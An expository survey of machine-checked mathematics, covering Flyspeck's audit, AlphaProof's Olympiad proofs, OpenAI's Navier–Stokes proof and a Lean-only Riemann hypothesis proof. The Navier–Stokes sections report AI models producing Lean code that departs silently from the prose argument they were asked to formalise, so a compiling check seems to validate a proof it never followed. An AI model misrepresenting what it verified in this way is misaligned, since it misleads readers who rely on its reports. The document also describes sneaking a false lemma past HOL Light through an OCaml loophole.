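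At first this lengthened the proof to nearly 600 pages, and Hales feared it would reach 1,000, largely because decomposition stars were complicated to describe exactly. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a simpler way to divide space. Hales rebuilt the proof around it and published the result in 2012 as a book, *Dense Sphere Packings*, which served as the blueprint for the formal proof. The final text is about 300 pages long.

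The blueprint states every hypothesis explicitly and breaks long proofs into short lemmas. It uses only a few major concepts, because each new one would have needed its own library of formal lemmas. It replaces planar graphs with the hypermaps that Gonthier had used for the four-colour theorem. Its chapters are as independent as possible, so that different people could work on them and readers can read just one. A seven-letter code links each lemma to its formal counterpart. In an earlier draft, Hales had gathered about 200 lemmas of elementary geometry into a separate collection, because the original relied most on the reader's intuition for these.

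So formalisation can make a proof more legible, as Gonthier claimed, although here it did so by giving Hales reasons to write a better text. Marchal's idea, which came from outside the project, shortened the written argument but added cases and lengthened the calculations. Hales and Ferguson had used the computer as a last resort in 1998, whereas the blueprint uses it freely and drops many laborious arguments that a patient reader could have followed by hand. The plan is now easier to understand, but more of the proof lies in computations that nobody reads.

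The formal scripts are not much help to a reader. Contributors wrote them in several styles, with Hales's private shorthand in some places and commands with Vietnamese names in others, and the project ended up with three slightly different list libraries.

### Adams's audit

Mark Adams, who had worked on Flyspeck, argues that an independent expert should audit any formal proof of this size and should assume that its creators might be dishonest. The auditor has to review the final statement, the definitions and the axioms, and also check whether the scripts produce the claimed theorem and whether the software could allow an invalid inference or display a formula misleadingly. If the proof is spread over several sessions or systems, the auditor must also check that the pieces fit together.

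Adams showed that the danger was real by changing an exponent in a Flyspeck lemma from 2 to 4, which made the lemma false, and getting HOL Light to accept it. HOL Light users write their proofs in OCaml, a general-purpose programming language, and one of Flyspeck's own utility functions used an undocumented OCaml feature that bypasses the kernel's protection. The trick added only a few words to the script, so an auditor who read all 450,000 lines of the project's main scripts could easily miss it.

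With Adams's method, nobody has to read the scripts. A modified version of HOL Light records the basic inferences, and a separate system replays them without running any of the project's own code. The doctored lemma would fail at the recording stage. Adams replayed the inferences in HOL Zero, a small proof assistant designed to be trustworthy, and used a stripped-down HOL Light as a second check. In *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, a discussion on the Lean forum, Chow (2025) points out that a separate checker may still use the same arithmetic library as the original.

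Adams applied this method to the written part of the proof. HOL Zero replayed it in about six hours and HOL Light in just over 30 minutes, and both ended with the same theorem. He inspected the list of axioms and found that the project had added none. He then read the formal statement and worked out, by dividing by *r*³ as above, that it matches the ordinary conjecture. He also confirmed that the formal definition of a packing requires distinct centres to be at least 2 apart. He did not check the remaining definitions, such as those of distance and of the number of elements in a set. Hales and colleagues give some evidence for these with a theorem that lists familiar properties of the main definitions, for example that the square root of a non-negative number is non-negative and squares to that number.

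Adams calls this audit partial, and not independent because of his role in the project. He discussed the connections between the parts but did not check them. About 600 separate HOL Light sessions proved the nonlinear inequalities, and HOL Light cannot normally pass a theorem from one session to another. The team built a modified version that accepts a theorem from another session if a digital fingerprint of its statement, and of all the definitions and axioms behind it, matches. An auditor would need to examine the design of this mechanism.

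The connection between Isabelle and HOL Light is weaker. The team translated the theorem about tame graphs by hand, and HOL Light takes the translated statement as an assumption. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". The risk is limited because the translation was rote copying and both systems take their list of graphs from the same file. Still, an error in one definition could mean that Isabelle proved something slightly different from what HOL Light assumes. Adams thought an auditor might bring the whole proof into a single session, but this would take substantial reworking of the Isabelle part and perhaps a month of processing. Experiments in 2018 suggested that HOL Light could classify the graphs itself in about 3,000 hours. In a text dated September 2022, Hales still described the merger as work in progress.

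## AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions

For the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, people planned the proof and computers worked through the cases. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system finds the whole argument and writes it directly in Lean. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems in that year's Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The proofs are short enough to print in a journal, but experienced Lean users found parts of them baffling.

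### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. A position is the list of goals still to prove, a move is a Lean tactic, and the program wins when no goals remain and Lean accepts the proof. It learns by the same method as AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess, shogi and Go.

A neural network suggests tactics for each position and estimates how promising the position is. The program uses both to build a tree, with the theorem at the root and a branch for each tactic it tries. Lean carries out the tactic and returns either the new goals or an error, and the program puts more effort into the branches that look best. Some tactics produce several goals, and the program has to prove them all. In the proof of `A ∨ ¬A`, for example, `by_cases` leaves two. The hardest of these goals determines the value of the position, according to a developer's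 blog post summarised by Rigby (2025) in *AlphaProof Paper*.

The network first learned from existing Lean code, but people have written too little of it to train a strong prover. DeepMind therefore took about a million problems in ordinary language and used a Gemini model to translate each into Lean in many ways. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). Some translations changed the meaning of the problem, but that did little harm, because the program still gets practice when it tries to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement. Whenever Lean accepts a proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest the tactics that led to it.

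AlphaProof continued training while it attempted hard contest problems. It generated variations of each problem, tried to prove or disprove them, and learned from its successes until it could solve the original.

### The 2024 result

AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6. Problem 6 was the hardest of the contest, and only five contestants solved it. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry question, Problem 4, within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version of it. Neither system solved the two combinatorics questions. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the four solutions and gave them all full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one short of the gold medal threshold.

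The score was equivalent to a silver medal, but students have two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days on some problems. People also translated the problems into Lean by hand. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO* reports that translating Problem 5, about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, apparently took DeepMind's team more than a day. The translators put each problem into a single theorem and turned its definitions into hypotheses, a practice that *IMO Lean formalization conventions* advises against.

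All three problems AlphaProof solved ask for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidate answers, according to a passage from DeepMind's 2025 *Nature* paper quoted in a forum thread begun by Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the candidates. The finished Lean proofs contain only the answers that worked, so a reader can't see how anyone might have arrived at them.

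### Problem 2 and the induction on 12

Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a* eventually stops changing as *n* grows. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the divisor is always 2. The proof that no other pair works relies on the number *ab* + 1.

If *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, then *ab* + 1 = 7. When *n* = 5, the two numbers are 35 and 245, and 7 divides both. When *n* = 6, they are 67 and 731, and 7 divides neither. This pattern repeats every time *n* increases by 6, so the greatest common divisor never becomes constant.

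The general argument is much the same. Neither *a* nor *b* shares a factor with *ab* + 1, so by Euler's theorem there is a number *k* for which *aᵏ* and *bᵏ* both leave remainder 1 on division by *ab* + 1. If *n* is one less than a multiple of *k*, then

*a*(*aⁿ* + *b*) = *aⁿ*⁺¹ + *ab*

leaves the same remainder as 1 + *ab*, which is zero. So *ab* + 1 divides *aⁿ* + *b*, and by symmetry it divides *bⁿ* + *a* too. If the greatest common divisor settles at some number *g*, then *ab* + 1 must divide *g*. But if *n* is a multiple of *k*, then *aⁿ* + *b* leaves the same remainder as 1 + *b*. So *ab* + 1 must divide *b* + 1 and, by symmetry, *a* + 1. It is too large to do so unless *a* and *b* are both 1.

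Lemmata finds that AlphaProof's argument more or less matches the nicest of the official solutions, but it is hard to recognise in the Lean text. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, announced the solutions on a Lean forum, where the mathematician Floris van Doorn went through the opening lines of this proof. It begins with an unnecessary induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, before it has introduced any variables. The claim does not involve 12, so the base case, for zero, is the original problem and contains the whole solution. In the induction step, the goal is identical to the hypothesis. Lean's `assumption` tactic is meant for this situation, but AlphaProof used `congr 26`, which matches two expressions part by part.

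The order of the argument is also odd. AlphaProof first proves that *if* *ab* + 1 divides *g*, then *a* and *b* are both 1, and only afterwards proves that *ab* + 1 does divide *g*. A person would be unlikely to work out the consequences before knowing that the claim was true. Kevin Lacker, another participant in the forum discussion, suggested that AlphaProof leaves tactics in the order the search found them. Lean's `suffices` tactic, which AlphaProof used repeatedly, allows this order by letting a proof use a claim first and prove it later.

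The main idea of the proof is to introduce *ab* + 1, but nothing in the proof explains why anyone would try it. Lemmata gave this idea as a hint to o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model that had failed to solve the problem in about a dozen attempts. With the hint and a suggestion to use Euler's theorem, the model wrote a valid prose proof.

DeepMind released the solutions with explanatory comments, which Lean experts had written because the proofs were otherwise "a bit annoying to understand". The *Nature* paper omits the comments to save space.

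### Problem 6 and its cases

The difficulties in Problem 6 go deeper than the notation. The problem concerns functions *f* from the rational numbers to the rational numbers. For every *x* and *y*, at least one of these equations must hold:

*f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y*  or  *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*).

The question is how many different values *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) can take for one such function, and the answer is at most two. One function that reaches this maximum rounds a number down to a whole number, then subtracts the amount removed by rounding. It sends 2.3 to 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 and −2.3 to −3 − 0.7 = −3.7, which add up to −2. For a whole number the sum is 0.

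The human solution that Lemmata sketches first proves that *f*(0) = 0, that *f* never takes the same value twice, and that it takes every rational value. It follows that *f* has an inverse, and that *f*(−*x*) is minus the inverse of *f* at *x*. These results hold for every function of this kind. AlphaProof's proof, as far as Lemmata can tell, establishes nothing general about *f*. It repeatedly substitutes values into the two equations and works through every resulting case. A reader can check each substitution and still not know why the limit is two.

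The Lean text also makes the proof harder to follow. Van Doorn found the expression `u (-a)` written with extra brackets, two `@` signs and a conversion arrow, none of which did anything.

### What a reward for acceptance leaves out

If the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts a proof, two valid proofs of the same statement earn the same reward, even if one begins with a pointless induction. Training then reinforces whichever proof the search finds, including any pointless steps. Lacker compared this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which would make seemingly random moves in a winning position because a win by one point counted as much as a win by twenty.

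The network was first trained on Lean code written by people, but rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepted would not preserve a human style over millions of training problems. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, thought the strange syntax looked more like "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" than the work of a model that reads human proofs.

AlphaProof's reward may have depended on more than whether Lean accepted the proof. *Alphaproof and the IMO*, a set of student slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, shows a reward of −1 beside the proof tree, which may mean that every tactic carried a penalty. Such a penalty would favour proofs with fewer steps, though if there was one, it didn't remove the induction on 12. Proofs with fewer steps can also be harder to read if each step does more. Jireh Loreaux noticed calls to `nlinarith`, a tactic that searches automatically for proofs of inequalities,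 in which AlphaProof had supplied extra facts together with their proofs. Each call counts as one tactic, however much reasoning it contains.

Myers guessed at another explanation for the redundant steps. Language models sometimes give better answers if they produce filler text first, because this allows more computation before the next useful word. If AlphaProof's padding worked the same way, it would show where the program needed more time, and would be worth studying. Nobody in the discussion reported testing this.

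Rewarding accepted proofs permits unreadable ones but does not guarantee them. The argument underlying AlphaProof's proof of Problem 2 is good, and in August 2024 David Renshaw published a video explaining a heavily cleaned-up version of the proof. Jason Rute thought language models could already do this kind of cleanup, but Lemmata tried it with little success.

Cleaning up a proof can't add an idea that it never contained. Jason Gross illustrated this with an imaginary proof of Fermat's last theorem for numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ that checks every case. Turning it into the known proof would be about as hard as proving the theorem from scratch. Problem 6 is a milder example. Removing all the useless symbols from AlphaProof's solution would still leave a list of cases. Readers can instead study a Lean proof that Myers wrote from the official solution, but an open problem has no official solution.

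Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Morrison would welcome an incomprehensible program that could confirm a small lemma, because knowing the lemma is true helps a researcher decide what to try next. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told *Nature* that the goal of mathematics is understanding, and that he wants more from AI than confirmation that a theorem is true. These views conflict when the whole proof of an important theorem is opaque, but not when only a small part is.

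### Erdős problem 1196

An AI-generated proof can also be both surprising and understandable. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, describes how Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT in April 2026 to solve a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1966. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no member divides another, such as the primes or {6, 10, 15}.

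People who had worked on the problem usually began by restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT left it in its original form, but Terence Tao of UCLA says its solution implicitly established a link between numbers and probability. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University compared the solution to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who is generally unimpressed by AI's results so far, called this one "reasonably interesting".

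These specialists could explain what was new about the method and how it differed from earlier attempts, which nobody could do with an opaque proof. Price, Lichtman, Tao and five others have since written a paper on the problem and further results. Price's collaborator Kevin Barreto used software from Math, Inc. to translate the proof into Lean automatically, so the result has both a readable argument and a mechanical check.

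AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 uses a familiar technique, substitution, so many times that the reader loses track of the argument. ChatGPT's proof uses an unfamiliar strategy that an expert can understand and discuss. This suggests that readers have less trouble with a strange machine-made idea than with a proof in which they can't identify any idea, although the comparison wasn't controlled because the models and problems were different.

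### What has overtaken AlphaProof

At the 2025 Olympiad, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced unofficial gold medals for newer models that had solved five of the six problems. The mathematician Emily Riehl writes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs of five problems and ByteDance's system solved four.

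In May 2026 DeepMind researchers described AlphaProof Nexus in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). A general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, drafts the Lean proof and can pass unfinished parts to AlphaProof. The researchers report that the system solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems they tried, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. They then tried the same nine on a much simpler system, in which Gemini revises its draft in response to Lean's error messages until Lean accepts it. The simpler system solved all nine, although it cost more on the hardest ones, and AlphaProof on its own solved none.

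The newer system's proofs still have to pass Lean's checks, but its working is easier to follow. One of the nine problems concerns sums of two numbers, the first written with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and the second with only 0s and 1s in base 4. The question is whether such sums always make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to any large limit, and the answer is no. In an example run the researchers describe, AlphaProof failed to prove the central claim in one piece, so Gemini broke it into lemmas. One lemma is that some power of 3 lies close to some power of 4, and another is that the sums leave gaps at such places. AlphaProof could then prove everything. A reader can guess the plan from the names Gemini gave these lemmas, `exists_k_m_ratio_close` and `gap_at_aligned_scale`.

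Breaking up the claim helped the search as well as the reader, so a system whose proofs are checked only by Lean may still have a reason to produce some structure. Other features of AlphaProof Nexus could also explain the difference. Gemini learned from human writing, and the full system ranks its drafts partly by clarity. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the versions by cost and success rate, so their comparison doesn't show how much each feature contributes to legibility. Members of the team also did some of the explaining, because they wrote the prose versions of the proofs using drafts from the system.

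## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the Lean version that differs from it

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published two AI-produced versions of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, a 166-page paper in ordinary mathematical language and a formal proof in Lean. Mathematicians soon agreed that the theorem was true, mainly because the formal proof passed Lean's check. A month later, three researchers showed that the Lean version proves some steps differently from the paper, so the check doesn't show that the paper's argument is right.

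### What OpenAI claimed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If the density is constant, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*  and  ∇·*u* = 0,

where *u* is the velocity at each point and time, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity and *f* is an outside force such as gravity. The question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", which here means that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

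The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements about the Navier–Stokes equations. According to statements A and B, the equations always have a smooth solution when no outside force acts on the fluid, A in infinite space and B in a space that repeats periodically. According to C and D, in the same two settings, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no solution stays smooth forever. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof of C and D. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* describes the two Lean theorems as covering every positive viscosity.

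A and C could both be true, because A concerns only fluids with no outside force. OpenAI's result leaves open whether such a fluid can blow up. Scientific American reports that most experts leave the force, *f*, out when they write the problem because they assume it doesn't affect blow-up. The result meets the official terms but answers a narrower question than many of them had in mind.

When a force is allowed, mathematicians can also write down a velocity that blows up, choose a pressure, and define *f* as whatever makes the equation balance. The velocity is then a solution, but *f* will usually blow up too. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built singular solutions to related equations by combining infinitely many smooth ones, but that the combined force was not smooth. OpenAI's solution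 is a vortex that gets narrower and longer as it spins faster. The terms that grow without limit cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

One such flow is not enough to prove C, because the same force and starting flow might also allow a solution that never blows up. The proof must also rule that out.

A group of agents, about 10,000 of them running at once, found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and producing about 130 billion tokens of text. The agents ran on an internal model. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours on the Lean version. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) gives the Lean version's length as 616,000 lines. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, believes that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies using their work.

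### What mathematicians learned from the paper

James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that he found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or explain how its ideas connect. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting, but says that for now it "doesn't teach us much".

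Buckmaster called OpenAI's paper "a terribly written paper". He is a rival, but he was just as harsh about his own work. He called one of the three papers that he and Alpöge had rushed out "AI slop" and apologised for it. Unlike OpenAI's paper, though, those three were based on ideas that somebody understood. Gamburd notes that Buckmaster explained the main ones to Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call.

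Gamburd distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs that nobody could read, and puts OpenAI's in the first group. When he wrote, soon after the announcement, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all of it. The mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof. So the paper was hard to read, but it was too early to conclude that nobody would ever understand it.

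Even so, Gómez-Serrano told NPR that mathematicians seemed to agree the result was correct, because the Lean code compiled. That the code compiled is good evidence for the theorem, but it would support the argument in the 166 pages only if the code followed that argument.

### A false proof with a correct translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, posted on 6 October, begin with a much smaller theorem. Let

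*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1.

The theorem states that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof, which claims that *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, since *p*(0) is 1 but the product at *x* = 0 is −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because *x* − 1 is negative when *x* < 1.

They asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a valid proof that used the correct roots. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the theorem follows because a square is never negative. Lean would have rejected the false factorisation, so the model could not produce code that both compiled and followed the argument. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original proof was sound.

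Models can also change correct proofs. Another test used the theorem that if *A* is a real symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of *A*² have a non-negative sum. The prose proof first changes coordinates so that *A* has zeros off the diagonal. The model skipped this step and used the fact that, by symmetry, the sum is already a sum of squares. The model's proof is arguably better, but it doesn't verify the original proof.

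The Lean version can differ from the prose proof because these systems use the prose as a guide for drafting Lean code, then revise the code until Lean accepts it. Success depends on Lean's acceptance, as AlphaProof's reward does. If the prose contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from the prose.

### Four derivatives or five

Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper concerns functions of two variables, *y*₁ and *y*₂, that repeat with period 1 in each. Given such a function *F* with average zero, the task is to find another, *φ*, for which

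(√2 − 1) ∂*φ*/∂*y*₁ + ∂*φ*/∂*y*₂ = *F*.

The lemma limits how rough *φ* can be. In the paper, it bounds the derivatives of *φ* up to order *m* by a constant times the largest derivative of *F* up to order *m* + 4. The closest theorem that Bastounis and colleagues found in the Lean code uses derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 5.

The two proofs differ in how they add up waves. *F* is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k* = (*k*₁, *k*₂), and the waves with larger |*k*| oscillate faster. Dividing each wave by a fixed multiple of (√2 − 1)*k*₁ + *k*₂ gives *φ*. Because √2 is irrational, this number is zero only at *k* = (0, 0), but it can be as small as about 1/|*k*|, so the division can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |*k*|. Taking *m* derivatives enlarges it by a further |*k*|ᵐ. Bounded derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 4 make its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|*k*|ᵐ⁺⁴,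 so each wave in the *m*th derivatives of *φ* has size at most about 1/|*k*|³. Roughly *r* pairs have |*k*| close to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of *r* × 1/*r*³ = 1/*r*² over all *r*, which is finite.

The Lean proof uses a general-purpose lemma that leaves 1/|*k*|⁴ instead. That sum is finite too, but the lemma uses one more derivative than necessary. The Lean estimate is therefore weaker than the paper's, but still strong enough to complete the Lean proof.

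This mismatch gives no reason to think the paper's lemma is false, and the calculation above supports it. That support comes from following the argument, not from Lean, which checked a different estimate.

### The pressure bound

The other mismatch is more substantial and occurs where the proof rules out a second solution. Suppose two solutions have the same force and starting flow. Let *w* be the difference between their velocities and *π* the difference between their pressures. The aim is to show that *w* is zero everywhere.

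The proof looks at a large ball of radius *R*. It uses a weight *χ* that equals 1 inside the ball and falls smoothly to 0 further out, and it has to limit the effect of the pressure in the region where the weight falls, which is the integral of *π* *w*·∇*χ*. The paper's limit is

*C*(*B* + 1)√*B*/*R* + *E*,

while the Lean code proves the limit

*C*(√*B* + 1)(*A*/*R* + 1/*R*²) + *E*.

Here *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *R*, *B* measures the size of *w* in and around the ball, and *A* measures how steeply *w* varies there. In both limits, *E* is *C* times the fourth root of *B*³/*R*⁷. Only the Lean limit depends on *A*. An inequality in the paper implies that *B* can't be large unless *A* is, but deriving the paper's limit from the Lean one would require the reverse, that *A* can't be large unless *B* is. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment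 and the paper's holds at almost every moment.

The arguments differ as well. Both use an operation called the Riesz transform, which recovers the pressure from the velocities. The paper applies it to products of the velocities and cites a published theorem to show that the result can't be too large. The Lean proof moves the transform onto the other factor in the integral, where a more elementary fact is enough. This introduces a term that involves the slope of *w*, which is where *A* comes from. This route probably saved work, because Lean doesn't accept citations and the published theorem would have needed a formal proof.

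Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of checking. But when Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each of these two passages, it described the mismatch in just over three minutes. Their prompts had already named the passage and suggested a mistranslation, which made the task much easier than finding a mistranslation in 166 pages. The result still suggests that models could do part of the comparison.

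### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. He and his co-authors make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct.

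Calling them "two distinct proofs" may overstate the difference. In both examples, the Lean code has a recognisable counterpart to the paper's step that serves the same purpose by a different method. This looks more like one plan with different details, although two examples are too few to be sure. Bastounis and colleagues expect that there are more examples.

People who formalise proofs often change them. The Flyspeck team changed the proof of the Kepler conjecture that Hales and Ferguson announced in 1998, but it said so plainly, and Hales's blueprint gave readers the version it checked. OpenAI described its repository as formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers. That description is fair for the main theorems, but Lemma 8.6 is also a result in the paper, and a reader could easily assume that Lean had checked it as written.

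This matters little for the theorem itself. A sceptic has to confirm that the formal statements mean what C and D mean, and can then rely on the kernel. But mathematicians also read proofs for methods they can use elsewhere, and someone who borrows the paper's pressure bound for a different problem has no formal guarantee that it is true. Translating the Lean code back into prose would not solve this, because someone would have to check the translation.

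### How hard is faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of automatic translation. Suppose a textbook takes a polynomial *P*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) with whole-number coefficients and defines *N* as the smallest *n* for which *P* = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ. It then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

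The algebra is trivial, but *N* may not exist. For example, if *P* is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, every *n* has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0. The textbook's sentence then refers to a number that doesn't exist, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate it. Lean will still accept a translation, because its library function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. *N* becomes 0, *r* becomes 1, and the identity holds.

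The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial with *k* ≥ 9, whether *N* exists, even if the algorithm can consult an oracle that solves the halting problem (the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops). The proof uses a classic result that, for any program, mathematicians can construct a polynomial *P* that has a solution at *n* exactly when the program stops on input *n*. *N* then exists if the program runs for ever on some input. The oracle can check any single input, but there are infinitely many to check.

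The problem becomes even harder, with no upper limit, as the definition of *N* alternates more times between "for every" and "there exists". This is why Bastounis and colleagues say informally that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

The result assumes that, for every polynomial, the translator must give either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists. As Bastounis and colleagues recognise, the theorem doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know". Such a translator could translate the definition only when given a proof that *N* exists, which a careful author would normally supply anyway. Human translators face the same limit. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems even though no algorithm can decide which mathematical statements are provable.

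The theorem also has little to do with the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. Every quantity in Lemma 8.6 is well defined, and the Lean code differs because a model took another route and nothing in the process stopped it. The theorem rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it leaves open whether people or software can compare a particular paper with its Lean code.

Bastounis and colleagues discuss a Meta project that is a better guide to current practice. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems did most of the checks on whether the translations were faithful. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, couldn't find one without a fatal error. These errors were in the statements themselves, which is more serious than a changed proof.

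### The October releases

On 6 October, the date of the paper by Bastounis and colleagues, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof, including a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, a reader still needs to know whether that proof follows the manuscript.

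Three more announcements followed on 26 October, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI claimed a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn round. It also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. It released the model's output for both so that experts could start working out what the results mean.

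The third claim concerns another Millennium problem, whether the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists, but it has not released the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists will decide what to do with the proof, but first wants to be convinced that it is correct. At a Royal Society meeting on 29 October, Kevin Buzzard said that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

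## The Riemann hypothesis proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, Buckmaster's collaborator on the fluid equations, announced that he and Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. He published the proof only in Lean, in about 17 million lines, whereas OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof both in Lean and as a paper. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib vouched for Alpöge's proof the next day. In early December James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understood it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

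### What the hypothesis states

For any number *s* greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

It also equals a product with one factor for each prime. The factor for 2 is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/8ˢ + …, the factor for 3 is 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + …, and so on. Multiplying these factors gives each term of the sum exactly once, because every whole number is a product of primes in only one way. The sum over all whole numbers therefore contains information about the primes.

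Mathematicians extend ζ to complex numbers, which have the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1 and *a* is the real part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also has infinitely many other zeros, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part 1/2.

These other zeros control how irregular the primes are. A standard formula predicts how many primes there are up to *x*, and each zero adds a wave to the error in that prediction. If the zero has real part *a*, the height of its wave grows roughly like *xᵃ*. The real parts of the zeros are symmetric around 1/2, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, whose wave would grow faster. The error is therefore smallest if every real part is 1/2. It then grows only slightly faster than √*x*.

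Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of the first trillion whole numbers, where the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262. The square root of a trillion is a million, so the error is well within the expected range. But no amount of counting can rule out a much larger error further on.

Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of similar functions called Dirichlet L-functions. One of them is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which mathematicians use to compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3.

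### What Alpöge released

Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website with links to 14 archive files. The archives contain 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). That is about seven times the size of Mathlib, and ITHome reports that only one of the files contains comments.

In the note, Alpöge explained that he had released only Lean code because it would be inappropriate to post "some massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". He added in a footnote that he had tried for his own amusement and reached more than 250,000 pages. Many outlets reported this as the length of a real draft. On 23 November he said the figure was a joke and apologised for the confusion. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* also quotes him on the code: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." He said he should have cleaned it up but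 had run into unexpected difficulties.

The work took about six weeks. A timeline compiled by Claude begins on 6 October and ends on 16 November with the entry "GRH", for the generalised hypothesis. Few people expected a proof so soon. In August Anthropic had announced that Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, but said it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

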